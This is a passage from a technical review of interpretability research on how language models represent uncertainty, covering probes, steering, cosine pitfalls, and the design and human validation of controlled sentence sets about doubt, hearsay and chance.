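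Those experiments added more of the direction when a model's repeated answers varied in meaning but sounded confident. On one trivia set, the share of confident false answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to 26.2%. Correct answers also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%, and refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.6%. Using random vectors instead of the direction reduced confident false answers to 35.2%, so disturbing the activations accounts for some of the improvement. On another set, a random vector achieved about three quarters of the reduction. The effect on wording was more specific to the direction. On the first set, the direction raised the average hedging score of wrong answers from 0.37 to 0.54, while random vectors raised it only to 0.38.

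Ji and colleagues also compared personal expressions of uncertainty, such as "I simply don't know", with universal ones, such as "Nobody knows". They wrote a list of each kind, rescored the answers by similarity to each list, and extracted a direction from each set of scores. The two directions were very similar in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

This result doesn't show that the model represents personal ignorance and general unknowability in the same way, because the test is too weak. Both scores rank answers to the same trivia questions, which somebody can answer, so both probably mark mostly the same questions as uncertain. The lists also share entries, including "I'm not aware of any definitive answer", and the personal list contains a hearsay statement, "I've heard conflicting information on this topic".

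### Many directions for wrong answers

Cohen and colleagues gave models 16 sets of questions on everyday reasoning, facts, school science, maths and programming, and recorded whether each answer was right, ignoring the wording. They trained a separate linear probe for each question set at each layer to predict correctness from the activations.

The probes for Llama-3.1-8B had accuracies between 0.58 and 0.76, where guessing gives 0.50. These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy because they come from the best layer for each dataset. Even with the best layer chosen, the probe for a smaller Llama model scored only 0.44 on one maths dataset, which suggests that some of the results are noisy.

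Most probes did little better than guessing on question sets they weren't trained on, and the cosines between the probes' weight vectors were usually close to zero. The probes transferred much better among the three sets of maths problems and among the sets of factual questions. They also transferred better when Cohen and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions. Perhaps this training, which often encourages a model to decline questions it can't answer, gives the model a common response to different kinds of difficulty.

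The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The later study's fact questions include the three trivia sets that Ji and colleagues used, one in a slightly different version. On those sets, both teams found something shared. The apparent conflict comes mostly from maths, science and programming questions, which Ji and colleagues didn't test.

The papers also measure different properties. A model can state a false answer confidently or hedge a correct one, as in the Manhattan example, so a direction for hedging needn't predict errors. A probe can also predict errors without detecting doubt. The maths probe could respond to the number of steps in a problem, and the fact probe to how obscure a person is. Both would help predict mistakes, but there is no reason for them to share a direction. So the "types of uncertainty" in the title may be types of difficulty. They aren't speaker doubt,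 hearsay and objective chance, because all 16 sets test whether the model gets something right and none is about a random process.

### What a cosine near zero shows

Two probes can have nearly unrelated weights even when the underlying difference between the classes is the same, because training reduces a probe's weights on activations that vary a lot for other reasons, and those reasons can differ between datasets.

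Suppose that an activation has two numbers, and that right and wrong answers differ by (1, 1) on average in both a maths set and a trivia set. In the maths set, the first number has a variance of 100 within each class and the second a variance of 1. In the trivia set, the variances are the other way round. If the numbers vary independently, the best linear probe divides each part of the mean difference by its variance:

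*w*(maths) = (1/100, 1/1) = (0.01, 1)

*w*(trivia) = (1/1, 1/100) = (1, 0.01)

The cosine between these two directions is 0.02. If the numbers also follow bell curves and each cutoff lies halfway between the classes, each probe is right 69% of the time on its own set and 52% on the other. This resembles the pattern Cohen and colleagues found, but the cosine between the two differences in means is exactly 1. Sampling noise can also push cosines towards zero when activations have thousands of dimensions.

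The choice of method matters in real models too. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states as a number. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions.

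They also computed differences in means for accuracy and confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 in one layer. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, the cosine fell to −0.63 in another. Accuracy and confidence can therefore look unrelated, mildly aligned or strongly opposed in the same model, depending on the method, layer and prompt, and it would be a mistake to report any one of these results as the angle between them.

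In their steering experiment, Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then subtracted the low-confidence activations from the high-confidence ones for the same question. This cancels out topic and difficulty but not the instructions, so the direction may partly represent having been told to sound confident. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked that none of the answers used to build its confidence directions contained words such as *maybe* or *probably*, so the directions can't simply reflect hedged answers.

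One way to test whether two properties are distinct is to check whether activations predict each one beyond what the other already predicts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence and up to 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of confidence. Adding activations to calibrated confidence explained another 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence, and adding them to stated confidence explained another 45 points of the variation in calibrated confidence. This is stronger evidence for two distinct signals than an angle between weights, because it measures prediction directly.

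### Why probes transfer badly

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied the parts of a correctness probe one at a time. They compared 19 kinds of input, including activations, attention patterns and token probabilities, on seven question sets. Probes did clearly worse on a new question set, especially if the format also changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice.

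They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC uses no cutoff, so the drop can't come only from a cutoff that suits one set and not another. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, so a poorly suited cutoff could still explain some of the failures they reported.

Simple linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions. Their advantage shrank on other question sets, where some measures with fewer inputs held up better, including one based on the model's ten highest token probabilities. This suggests that different kinds of question share a signal of likely error, but probes on raw activations also learn peculiarities of their training set. Nonlinear probes, which can fit more complicated patterns,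 generally transferred to other sets less well than linear ones.

The training data also changed the results. Probes often did worst when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation before the answer. Probes were better when another language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect than when the labels were based on word overlap. A researcher who trains a doubt probe with one prompt and a chance probe with another could therefore find poor transfer between them even if the model represents doubt and chance in the same way.

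### Ignorance and unpredictable words

An older experiment, reported in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), came closer to separating ignorance from chance. It started from the difference between two unfinished sentences. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next word probably lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and a model could not determine which one the writer chose, however much it knew.

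They used a larger model to decide which case applied. When a small model, such as LLaMA 7B, was uncertain about the next token, they ran the same text through LLaMA 65B. If the large model was almost certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the large model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled the token as unpredictable. They left out the cases in between from the main test, which made the test easier.

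A linear probe then predicted the label from the small model's activations alone. To keep the probe from relying on the amount of uncertainty, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes for narrow ranges of the small model's entropy. They also balanced the preceding token. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9, and probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on computer code.

Another method needed no training. It gave the small model a text followed by a possible next token, then the same text again without that token. A model that just lacks the answer should tend to copy the token it has seen. If the text has many natural continuations, a single example should change the model's prediction less. The method distinguished these two cases better than guessing.

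The probes may have relied partly on what kind of word came next, since the knowable tokens were often names, dates and technical terms. They also succeeded on code, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All the models are now old, but holding the amount of uncertainty constant is still a useful idea.

The labels don't match speaker doubt and objective chance, though. In "The neighbour left my parcel in the", the parcel's location is settled, but even a huge model has no way to predict it from the text, so the method would label the next word unpredictable. It would give the same label to the result of a die roll.

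A common formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty has the same limitation. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give it as

H(*y* | *x*) = E[H(*y* | *x*, θ)] + I(*y*; θ | *x*).

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and θ the model's parameters. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty that remains once the parameters are fixed. The second is the epistemic part, the uncertainty that knowing the right parameters would remove.

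Suppose two sets of parameters are equally plausible. If one places Riga in Latvia with certainty and the other places it in Estonia with equal certainty, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic. For a fair coin about to be tossed, both sets give heads a probability of 50%, so the whole bit is aleatoric. Both sets also give 50% for a coin that has already landed out of sight, so the formula counts the speaker's doubt about that coin as chance.

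Liang and colleagues stress that the boundary between ignorance and irreducible uncertainty depends on the available information. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate when a second is added, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible turns out to be ignorance. They set this distinction aside and list four places in a model where researchers measure uncertainty: the updates that parts of a layer make, the activations, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers.

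These places can give different results. In one of their illustrations, a model's sampled answers to a maths question all give the same wrong number, so the answers' meanings show no uncertainty, yet the activation lies near a direction for uncertainty. In another, the token probabilities are spread over many ways of phrasing an opinion, but every sampled answer takes the same side. So a study that finds "uncertainty" in activations and one that finds none in the answers may both be right.

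Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty while small models worked through maths and logic problems. Their epistemic measure is how strongly a token's probability responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and their aleatoric measures use the token probabilities directly. Together, the measures predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. The aleatoric measures alone predicted this slightly better than the epistemic measure alone, although the answer to a school maths problem involves no chance. In such work, "aleatoric" describes how a quantity is calculated, and that quantity can include uncertainty due to ignorance. Calculating the two quantities doesn't show that the model represents them along different directions.

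### The evidence behind a belief about a coin

A person can predict heads with a probability of 50% because she knows that a coin is fair, or because she knows almost nothing about it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the *content* of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the *weight*. For someone who starts with no preference among possible biases and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be

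*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. If that toss lands heads, the probability for the following toss rises to 3/5, or 60%, in the first case, but only to 22/43, or about 51%, in the second, because two tosses leave more doubt about the coin's bias than 40 do.

To measure weight in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, Li, Wu and colleagues gave each model evidence about a coin, added *m* new tosses, and compared how strongly the old and new evidence affected its prediction:

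*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

Here *a* is the remaining influence of the old evidence and *S* is the influence of the new evidence. If 16 new tosses have a quarter as much influence as the old evidence, the old evidence is equivalent to 64 tosses.

A model's estimate should give a full record of 64 coin tosses the weight of 64 tosses, and a sentence that states only the counts should get the same weight. The models gave the record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the counts the weight of 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

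The results also depended on how the model was asked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token probability of heads followed the record of 64 tosses fairly well but hardly responded to a stated rate. By contrast, numerical estimates from the three smallest models generally followed stated rates and counts much more closely than the record. As with dice, a model's next-token probabilities and its stated odds can differ, so a direction for "the coin's probability" may depend on which of the two a researcher uses.

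Li, Wu and colleagues then tried to install a belief by steering. They subtracted the average activation for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads, and added the result to a model's activations. This could produce the same prediction as a real record. But in the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid the effect, whereas a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect persisted in a 27-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

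They conclude that models represent an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text. The measurements of weight support this, but the steering result is weaker evidence. The steering vector came from records that differed in their share of heads, so there was little reason to expect it to carry information about the number of tosses. Subtracting the activations for records of 8 tosses from those for records of 64, with the same share of heads, would test more directly whether the activations encode weight.

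### Doubt that a model only reads

None of these results shows that a direction that tracks a model's uncertainty about its own predictions or answers also responds when the model merely reads "The parcel might be in the hall."

No published study appears to have compared a probe for a model's own doubt with a probe for doubt expressed in a text. Among studies of how models read expressed doubt, Sridhar and colleagues come closest, but they measured only the distance between hedged and unhedged versions of a text, not the model's own uncertainty.

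A model's representations of its own uncertainty and of a speaker's doubt seem likely to overlap somewhat, since Belem and colleagues found that the truth of a statement shifts a model's estimate of the speaker's confidence. But a model that has high confidence in its answer about Peru's capital and still identifies Maria's doubt about it must somehow distinguish her uncertainty from its own.

A researcher could test this by choosing facts that a model always gets right and facts that it usually gets wrong, then writing each one with and without *might*. A probe for the model's own doubt should respond only to which group the fact is in, while a probe for doubt expressed in the text should respond only to *might*. If one probe responded to both, the model may use a shared direction for the two kinds of doubt, or reading *might* could make the model itself less certain.

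The hedging direction from Ji and colleagues would be a good candidate for this comparison because it comes from ordinary trivia questions. If it separated plain sentences from sentences with *might*, that couldn't be because the probe had learned to detect *might* in its training questions. The direction could still represent hedging words in general, since the models were about to write such words in their answers.

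Steering could help settle that. A researcher could add the hedging direction while a model processes a sentence in which Maria is certain of something, then ask the model to rate Maria's confidence as a number, so that hedged wording in the answer couldn't be mistaken for Maria's doubt. If the number fell, the direction would affect how the model interprets other people's certainty as well as how it words its own answers.

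## Building sentence sets that fix the wording and change the source of uncertainty

To test whether a model treats doubt, hearsay and chance differently, a researcher needs texts that end in the same sentence and differ only in why that sentence is uncertain. No published set appears to do this for all three. The example here uses a village lottery and the target sentence "The winning ball may be red".

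Every version opens with "The village lottery takes one ball from an urn of red and blue balls." One of these contexts comes next, followed by the target.

| Version | Context | Is the colour settled? | The speaker's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The draw is tomorrow. | No | The mix of balls |
| Doubt | The draw was yesterday. I was there, and I half remember the result. | Yes | A weak memory |
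| Hearsay | The draw was yesterday. I missed it, but my neighbour told me that red won. | Yes | A report |
| Drawn but unseen | The draw was yesterday. I missed it, and I have heard nothing. | Yes | The mix of balls |
| Inferred | The draw was yesterday. I missed it, but I saw people who had bet on red celebrating. | Yes | A clue |
| Certain | The draw was yesterday. I was there, and I saw the red ball clearly. | Yes | Sight |

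The contexts are in the first person because putting "Rosa says" before the target would turn every version into a report. The target describes a state, and *may* with a state usually concerns the present. But "the winning ball" can also mean whichever ball wins tomorrow. Native speakers should still confirm that the sentence sounds natural in the chance version.

The version in which the lottery has been drawn but the speaker hasn't seen the result corresponds to the die under the cup, and it helps show what a probe detects. If a probe trained to separate the chance version from the half-remembered draw classifies the unseen draw as chance, it is probably detecting that the speaker has only the odds to go on, not that the result is still open.

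The inferred version likewise serves as a control for hearsay. A probe that separates the neighbour's report from a weak memory might respond to any outside evidence. The celebrating crowd is outside evidence but not a report, so including it helps test whether the probe responds to reports in particular.

The certain version is awkward because someone who clearly saw a red ball wouldn't say that it *may* be red. They would say "The winning ball is red", but a probe could then separate certain from uncertain versions by detecting *may*. A permission version keeps the word. After "The organisers are painting the balls, and these are the rules", the sentence "The winning ball may be red" means that the rules allow a red winning ball. The first control changes the wording and the second changes the sense of *may*, so both are worth including, though comparisons among doubt, hearsay and chance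 don't need either.

Some evidence suggests that context alone leaves a readable trace in activations. In a preliminary test for *U-Space* (2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that create a kind of uncertainty without naming it, then checked which words the difference in activations made more likely. Conflicting evidence favoured *controversial* and *contentious*, and missing information favoured *cannot* and *unable*. The other two categories were ambiguity and general uncertainty, so hearsay and chance had no category of their own. Their main method builds directions from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, which would bring those words back into the comparison.

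### Matching the strength of the evidence

People tend to give more extreme probabilities for matters that seem knowable than for random ones, so the sentences in an unmatched set may differ in the strength of their uncertainty as well as its source. Stating the odds avoids this by fixing the probability. For example, if seven of the ten balls are red and the draw is tomorrow, the probability of red is 0.7.

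For hearsay, let half the balls be red, and let the neighbour, who saw the draw, name the right colour seven times in ten whichever colour wins. If she says "red", Bayes' rule gives

P(red | she says red) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

The numerator is the probability that the ball is red and she says so. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the ball is blue and she wrongly says "red". In the doubt version, a memory that is right seven times in ten gives the same probability, 0.7.

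Both conditions matter. If the urn in the hearsay version also held seven red balls, the report would raise the probability of red to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. If the colours are equally common, a neighbour who is always right about red but right about blue only four times in ten is also right seven times in ten overall. But when she says "red", the probability that the ball is red is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63.

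The numbers themselves could still reveal the class, because "seven red balls" appears only in the chance version. Swapping them fixes this for draws that have already taken place:

- Five of the ten balls are red, and the neighbour is right seven times in ten.
- Seven of the ten balls are red, and the neighbour is right five times in ten.

If she says "red", both versions give a probability of 0.7. In the first, all the useful evidence comes from her report. In the second, it all comes from the urn, because her report is no better than a coin toss. The two versions contain the same numbers, but the speaker relies on different evidence in each.

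Stating the odds has drawbacks, though. Ordinary hearsay rarely comes with a record of the source's accuracy, and "right seven times in ten" describes a neighbour in the terms we use for dice. If a model's activations look alike for hearsay and chance, the cause could be the odds stated in both.

Researchers can instead leave out the numbers and ask people how probable red is after reading each version. They can then adjust the wording, for example by changing "half remember" to "vaguely remember" or the neighbour to an organiser, until the average ratings are close. They should also match the spread of ratings, since readers will disagree about whether to trust the neighbour.

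Matching the versions on people's ratings doesn't guarantee that they match for the model. Jhang measured a discount for reports, so a model may treat a report that people rate at 0.7 as weaker evidence. Researchers can ask the model for its own estimate on every item and adjust for it. Building the set both with and without stated odds is safest, because a result that appears only with stated odds may come from the arithmetic.

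### Changing the marker and keeping the scenario

The lottery set shows how a model responds to a situation, but not how it responds to words such as *reportedly*. Testing that requires keeping the scenario fixed while changing the marker. Not every scenario works, because "Reportedly, the winning ball is red" is odd when the draw is tomorrow and false when the speaker is relying only on memory.

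A scenario that supplies both odds and a report allows all the markers: "Seven of the ten balls were red. The draw was yesterday. I missed it, but my neighbour told me that red won." The text can then end in any of these ways:

- The winning ball may be red.
- Reportedly, the winning ball is red.
- The winning ball has a chance of being red.

The draw is over, so the last sentence uses chance wording for what is now doubt. The mismatch is deliberate, because this set separates the wording from the situation. The scenario should state the timing, because readers would otherwise guess it from the marker and would not all have the same scenario in mind.

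Each class needs several markers, such as *might* and *perhaps* for doubt, or *supposedly* and *I'm told* for hearsay, so that a researcher can test the probe on markers it wasn't trained on. Even then, the classes could differ in other ways, such as how common or formal their markers are. A similar problem arose in *Light or Full Verb?* (Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner, 2026), which put two kinds of object after the same verb in the same sentence, as in "made a decision" and "made a cake". The activations separated the two kinds clearly, but people rated objects like *cake* at 4.82 on a five-point scale of concreteness and objects like *decision* at 3.00. Franzon and colleagues accept that concreteness probably explains part of the separation.

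### Tense and reporting verbs

In the first lottery table, only the chance version says "is tomorrow", so a probe trained to detect chance could just be detecting tense. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) describes linear probes trained to predict a word's base form and features such as past tense from its activation.

Adding a second event removes the difference:

- Chance: The party was yesterday and the draw is tomorrow. I have heard nothing about either.
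- Drawn but unseen: The draw was yesterday and the party is tomorrow. I have heard nothing about either.

The two contexts contain the same words, and their tenses come in the same order. They differ only in which event is already over. In half of the scenarios, the future event should come first, so that a probe can't rely on which event is nearer the target.

Reporting verbs need the same treatment, because *told* appears only in the hearsay version. Başar and colleagues found that accuracy on *may* and *must* fell when they removed the clause with verbs such as *assures* and *worries*, so this kind of cue can matter a good deal. A swap again keeps the words constant:

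- Doubt: I half remember the winning colour, and my neighbour told me the ticket price.
- Hearsay: I half remember the ticket price, and my neighbour told me the winning colour.

A simple swap can't turn a sentence about chance into one about hearsay, because a neighbour can't report the result of a draw that hasn't happened, though she can predict it. This suggests crossing the timing of the draw (over or still to come) with what the neighbour mentions (the colour or the ticket price). If she says before the draw that red will win, the text contains a claim about the colour, but the result is still open. With all four combinations in the set, neither the timing nor the word *told* indicates whether she mentioned the colour.

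Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows what can happen without crossed factors. The study concerns probes that are meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from an ordinary user. Test prompts usually look like exam questions and user prompts like casual requests, so purpose and format go together. Devbunova trained a probe on that contrast, then tried it on the two missing combinations:

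| Training data | Casual test prompts labelled as tests | User requests in exam format labelled as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tests and casual requests only | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 100.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had evidently learned the format. The second row is less conclusive than it looks because the items came from the same four groups as the training data, and both groups of user requests came from one collection. The probe may have learned to recognise that collection rather than a prompt's purpose.

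Rewriting can also introduce new clues. A language model had converted the user requests into exam format, and some of the rewrites included answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the first probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. If a language model drafts the lottery contexts, it is worth checking them for similar unintended clues.

### Topic words, names and length

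Every scenario should appear in every version, so that a probe can't separate the classes by topic. Suitable target sentences include "The chosen juror may be a teacher", with jurors picked by lot, and "The last throw may be a six". A shuffled pack of cards is a poor example of objective chance, because the top card is already settled once the shuffling stops. Names and roles should also appear equally often in each class, so that the hearsay doesn't always come from a neighbour.

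Even when scenarios are balanced, the training and test sentences still share words, so some scenarios should be left out of training completely. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with eight types of setting, such as a company and a laboratory. In each round, it trained a probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. It ran the Chinese and English versions separately so that a translation of a test item couldn't appear in the training data.

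At the very least, all versions of one scenario must stay on the same side of the train-test split. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split separated pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, because each test item closely resembled a training item from the other class. Keeping the pairs together gave 56%. Such leakage doesn't always matter, but preventing it takes no extra effort. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes for errors in reasoning, keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

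Contexts can also differ in length, which is easy to overlook. In the first table, the chance context has 4 words and the hearsay context has 15. The swapped contexts avoid this problem because they are the same length. For text collected from elsewhere, Devbunova sorted the test prompts into 30 length bands and took an equal number of user requests from each band. Before this matching, the median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. For constructed sentences, it is better to match the number of tokens, so that the target starts at the same position in every version.

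### What a classifier can do with the words alone

A word-count baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, so it shows how well the wording predicts the label. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside a model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and the score for always guessing the most common class.

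A probe's score matters less than how far it exceeds the score achieved from the words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that recognised ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Word counts alone reached 54.6%, so the activations added only 9 points. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 from activations, presumably because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

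One good recipe comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which used the same type of classifier and the same split for the baseline as for the probe. It tried four inputs:

- single words;
- single words and neighbouring pairs;
- sequences of three to five characters;
- the length of the text.

The strongest of the four then served as the baseline.

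On the swapped lottery contexts, a classifier that uses only single words must score exactly 50%. The two versions contain the same words, so it gives both the same label and gets one of them right. A classifier that uses word pairs can do better, because "draw was" occurs in one version and "draw is" in the other. These pairs should not help on a held-out scenario about jurors or dice, provided the second event also changes. If every scenario kept the party, "party was" would reveal the label in all of them.

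Items with misleading wording are a harder test. "My neighbour told me that the draw is tomorrow" contains a report, but the colour drawn is still a matter of chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deceptively worded requests to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes got all three labels right for 60% of the requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-based classifiers.

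A probe that beats the baseline can still be responding to something trivial. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, probes trained directly on the test material separated two groups perfectly even when the groups differed only in which variant of a text they came from. The lottery set should therefore include a dummy contrast, such as "The draw is tomorrow" against "The draw takes place tomorrow". If a probe separates these as well as it separates chance from doubt, its accuracy is little evidence that it detects the source of uncertainty. Retraining the probe on random labels is a further check. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) did this by giving each word a random category, to estimate how much of the probe's score came from memorising particular words. With lottery items, the random labels would go to whole context phrases.

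### Which token to read

The target is identical in every version of the main set, so in a left-to-right model any difference between readings at the same position in it must come from the context. The final full stop is the best default position because the model has processed the whole claim by then, whereas at *may* it hasn't yet processed *red*. Readings at *may* and *red* are useful checks, but the researcher should choose the main position before seeing any results.

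Activations can also be read at the full stop when the marker changes, because all three marked sentences end in *red*. Reading them at the marker would be a mistake, since *may* and *reportedly* would have different activations just because they are different words. The answer letters A and B in the pairs by Sridhar and colleagues cause the same problem.

Chat models add formatting after a user's text, so the last token of the input may not belong to the target. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first applied its probe at a line break that ended every prompt. Moving the probe to the last token of the answer text raised its accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. Part of that gain may come from the wording, because the answers could end in different words. The lottery target avoids this problem because it always ends in the same full stop.

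Another option is to combine activations from several tokens. *Mean pooling* averages them, and *max pooling* takes the highest value in each dimension. The evidence on which method works best is mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling was worse than the last token in every case, and mean pooling's gains on sentiment were too small to distinguish from noise. Max pooling may have done badly there because the study fitted its direction at the last token, then applied it to all the others.

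For the lottery items, any pooling should cover only the target sentence. Averaging over the whole text would include the context, and the probe could go back to detecting the words *told* and *tomorrow*.

### Checking the items with people

A researcher's label for an item records only the intended reading, so it has to be checked against how other people read the item. The *may* and *must* stories that Başar and colleagues used are a good model. *Neural Correlates of Modal Displacement and Discourse-Updating under (Un)Certainty* (Tulling, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes how the stories were validated in an online survey, which was separate from the brain-imaging experiment and much larger than its sample of 25 adults.

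They replaced the modal in each of the 160 items with a gap and asked participants which of four unambiguous words fitted best: *obliged*, *allowed*, *likely* or *certain*. The first two count as root and the others as epistemic. They recruited 320 participants and kept 297 after excluding non-native speakers and people who failed attention checks. Each item received about 30 judgements and passed if at least 70% matched the intended sense.

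In the first round, 137 items passed. Tulling and colleagues rewrote the other 23 and tested them again, and 18 of these passed. They revised the last five with the help of native speakers and included them without another survey. This kind of cutoff lets some weak items through. If 60% of all readers would choose the intended sense, an item with 32 judgements still has about a one in nine chance of reaching 70%.

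For the lottery items, judges could answer three concrete questions:

- Is the colour of the winning ball already settled?
- Could somebody find it out now?
- Has anyone told the speaker what it is?

The intended answers to the three questions are all no for chance, all yes for hearsay, and yes, yes and no for doubt. A further question about the speaker's evidence would separate a weak memory from a clue or the mix of balls. Judges should also rate how natural the target sounds in its context. Each person should see only one version of a scenario, because seeing two would draw attention to the difference.

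### Why a language model shouldn't be the judge

Collecting dozens of human judgements on each of hundreds of items is expensive, and one alternative is to have a language model check the items. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. They used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judges each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judges each. The validators were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna.

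When choosing the better English sentence, the three models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. People rejected only 19 of the 348 labels, so a validator that approved every label would agree with them on about 95% of pairs without catching any bad ones.

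The models' objections were also biased. Tang and Qu scored ten open models on the pairs that people supported. These ten were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs the main validator had flagged as faulty than on pairs it had accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised their average accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random made no difference. In a replication on Dutch pairs, for which Tang and Qu fixed the method in advance, the gap between flagged and accepted pairs was 13.4 points.

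Part of the gap reflects general difficulty, since the models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge objected to. The English results on bad labels are imprecise because there were only 19 such labels. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the main effect is on absolute scores.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the same bias affects items about doubt, hearsay and chance, but it seems likely. A model asked to discard items with an unclear source of uncertainty might keep those in which *told* or *tomorrow* makes the answer obvious, and a probe would then score better than on the full set that people approved.

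A language model can still help find problems, as long as people make the decision. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them, since many will be valid and unusually informative. They also recommend using several judges and publishing each judge's answers. In their English and French data, a panel of three people identified bad labels better than any model did.

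## Testing whether the three kinds share one direction

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared doubt, hearsay and chance inside one model. The closest studies cover parts of the question. Başar and colleagues separated knowledge from permission, Sridhar and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged sentences, and Jhang tested hearsay using models' answers rather than their activations.

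A model's activations can contain information that its answers miss. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) had models grade the evidence behind clinical claims on four levels. The median model gave the right grade 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while a linear estimator applied to its activations was right 47% of the time.

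### A vector for each kind

With the lottery texts, a researcher can average the activations at the final full stop for each version and subtract the average for the certain version:

*v*(doubt) = μ(doubt) − μ(certain),

and likewise for *v*(hearsay) and *v*(chance). If the model has a single scale of uncertainty, the three vectors point the same way, though one may be longer than another. If it keeps the kinds entirely separate, they are at right angles. A model that covers the cases in between is

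*v*(*k*) = *s* + *u*(*k*),

where *s* is common to all three kinds and *u*(*k*) belongs to kind *k* alone. Suppose that the *u* parts are at right angles to *s* and to each other. The dot product of any two of the vectors is then |*s*|², because every other term is zero. If the vectors are equally long, their cosine is the share of their squared length that comes from *s*, so a cosine of 0.5 means that half is shared.

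On these assumptions, all three dot products should be equal. They may well differ, because doubt and hearsay both concern a draw that is over. If *v*(doubt) · *v*(hearsay) is clearly the largest, those two kinds share something that chance lacks.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues describe this kind of partial sharing for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in the sense of describing ethical behaviour. They conclude that some directions in a model separate true from false statements of every type, some do so for only one type, and many do so for a few.

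If the certain sentence is "The winning ball is red", all three vectors include the difference between *is* and *may*, and *s* might be only that difference. One can avoid this by ending every version with a neutral sentence, such as "That is all I can tell you about the winning ball", and reading the activations at its full stop. This measures how the model represents the situation rather than the uncertain sentence. If *s* is large there too, it can't come only from *may*.

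### What a pooled probe can hide

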